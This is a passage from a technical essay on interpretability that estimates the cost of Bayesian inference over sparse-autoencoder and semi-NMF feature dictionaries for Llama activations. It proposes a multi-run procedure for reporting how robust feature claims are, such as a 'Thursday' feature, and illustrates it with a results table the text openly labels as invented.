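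*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) also concerns the probability that a feature is present in a given input when the dictionary is known. It proves that, for almost every dictionary, no encoder that applies a single fixed projection to the activations and then a nonlinear function, as an ordinary SAE encoder does, can compute this probability exactly. When features overlap, evidence for one depends on which others are present. A better encoder could give a monitor more accurate probabilities, but they would still depend on the dictionary being right.

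No published study appears to have computed a posterior over whole feature dictionaries for neural network activations, though relevant work could exist under another name.

### How large the problem would be

Shafran and colleagues' smallest dictionary for Llama is large by the standards of Bayesian NMF, but it is tiny next to a large SAE:

| | 100 semi-NMF features | 131,072 SAE features |
|---|---|---|
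| Neurons or dimensions | 14,336 | 4,096 |
| Entries in the dictionary | 1.4 million | 537 million |
| Storage for 1,000 samples, at 4 bytes per entry | 5.7 gigabytes | 2.1 terabytes |

Masood and Doshi-Velez's largest problem, the autism records, had about 174,000 unknowns, including the coefficients. The semi-NMF dictionary alone has eight times as many entries.

The arithmetic would still be manageable. If the 200 sentences contain 3,000 tokens, each round of a Gibbs sampler needs roughly 9 billion multiplications. Running 40,000 rounds takes about 3 × 10¹⁴ multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in minutes. Moving between solutions would be harder, especially when each feature can use only 143 of the 14,336 neurons. The sampler would then have to swap neurons in and out of features, and most single swaps would make the fit worse. The Stein weights need a smooth posterior,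 so they don't work with this hard limit.

For the SAE, each of billions of tokens also has its own coefficients, which are too many to update in every round. A researcher could use a sample of tokens or approximate the posterior around each trained SAE, but the approximation would miss solutions that training didn't find.

### A practical report for semi-NMF

A semi-NMF study doesn't need a full posterior to show how much its conclusions depend on one dictionary. For a setup like Shafran and colleagues', a workable procedure would be:

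1. **State the main claims before running the comparison.** Each claim should be something a program can check in any dictionary, such as whether amplifying the neurons exclusive to the "Thursday" feature raises the logit for "Thursday".
2. **Run the factorization from at least 50 random starts.** Keep every run whose error is within a stated tolerance, perhaps 1% of the lowest, and report how many runs failed. If 5% of starts lead to a particular kind of solution, 50 runs have an 8% chance of missing it and 100 runs have a 0.6% chance.
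3. **Match the features one to one.** Compare both the vectors and the coefficients with those of a reference run, and compare the scores with a chance baseline. Report the recurrence rate of each feature, which is the share of accepted runs that contain a good match. With 50 runs, a rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.
4. **List what the reference dictionary lacks.** Matching only to a reference hides features that recur in other runs, so these need their own list.
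5. **Give a range for each claim.** Report the lowest and highest values across the accepted runs, then search for counterexamples by adding a term to the loss that rewards dictionaries for contradicting the claim. The true range may still be wider.
6. **Change the assumptions.** Repeat the analysis with different limits on neurons per feature, numbers of features and samples of text. In a Bayesian analysis, use at least two priors that a reasonable researcher might choose, and show what each implies without the data.

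The main results could fit into a short table. The numbers here are invented:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Accepted runs | 50 of 60 |
| Runs with a "Thursday" feature | 44 of 50 |
| Effect of its exclusive neurons on Thursday's logit | +2.9 to +4.7 in those 44 runs |
| Search for a counterexample | Found a dictionary within the tolerance that has no "Thursday" feature |
| Runs with the feature at other neuron limits | 45 of 50 at 2%, 21 of 50 at 0.5% |
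| Features missing from the reference dictionary | 12 that recur in at least half of the other runs |

With these results, a researcher could say that the method usually finds a "Thursday" feature at the 1% limit and that, whenever it does, the feature's exclusive neurons promote the word. The results would not support the claim that every good factorization contains such a feature, or that 88% is the probability that the network uses one.
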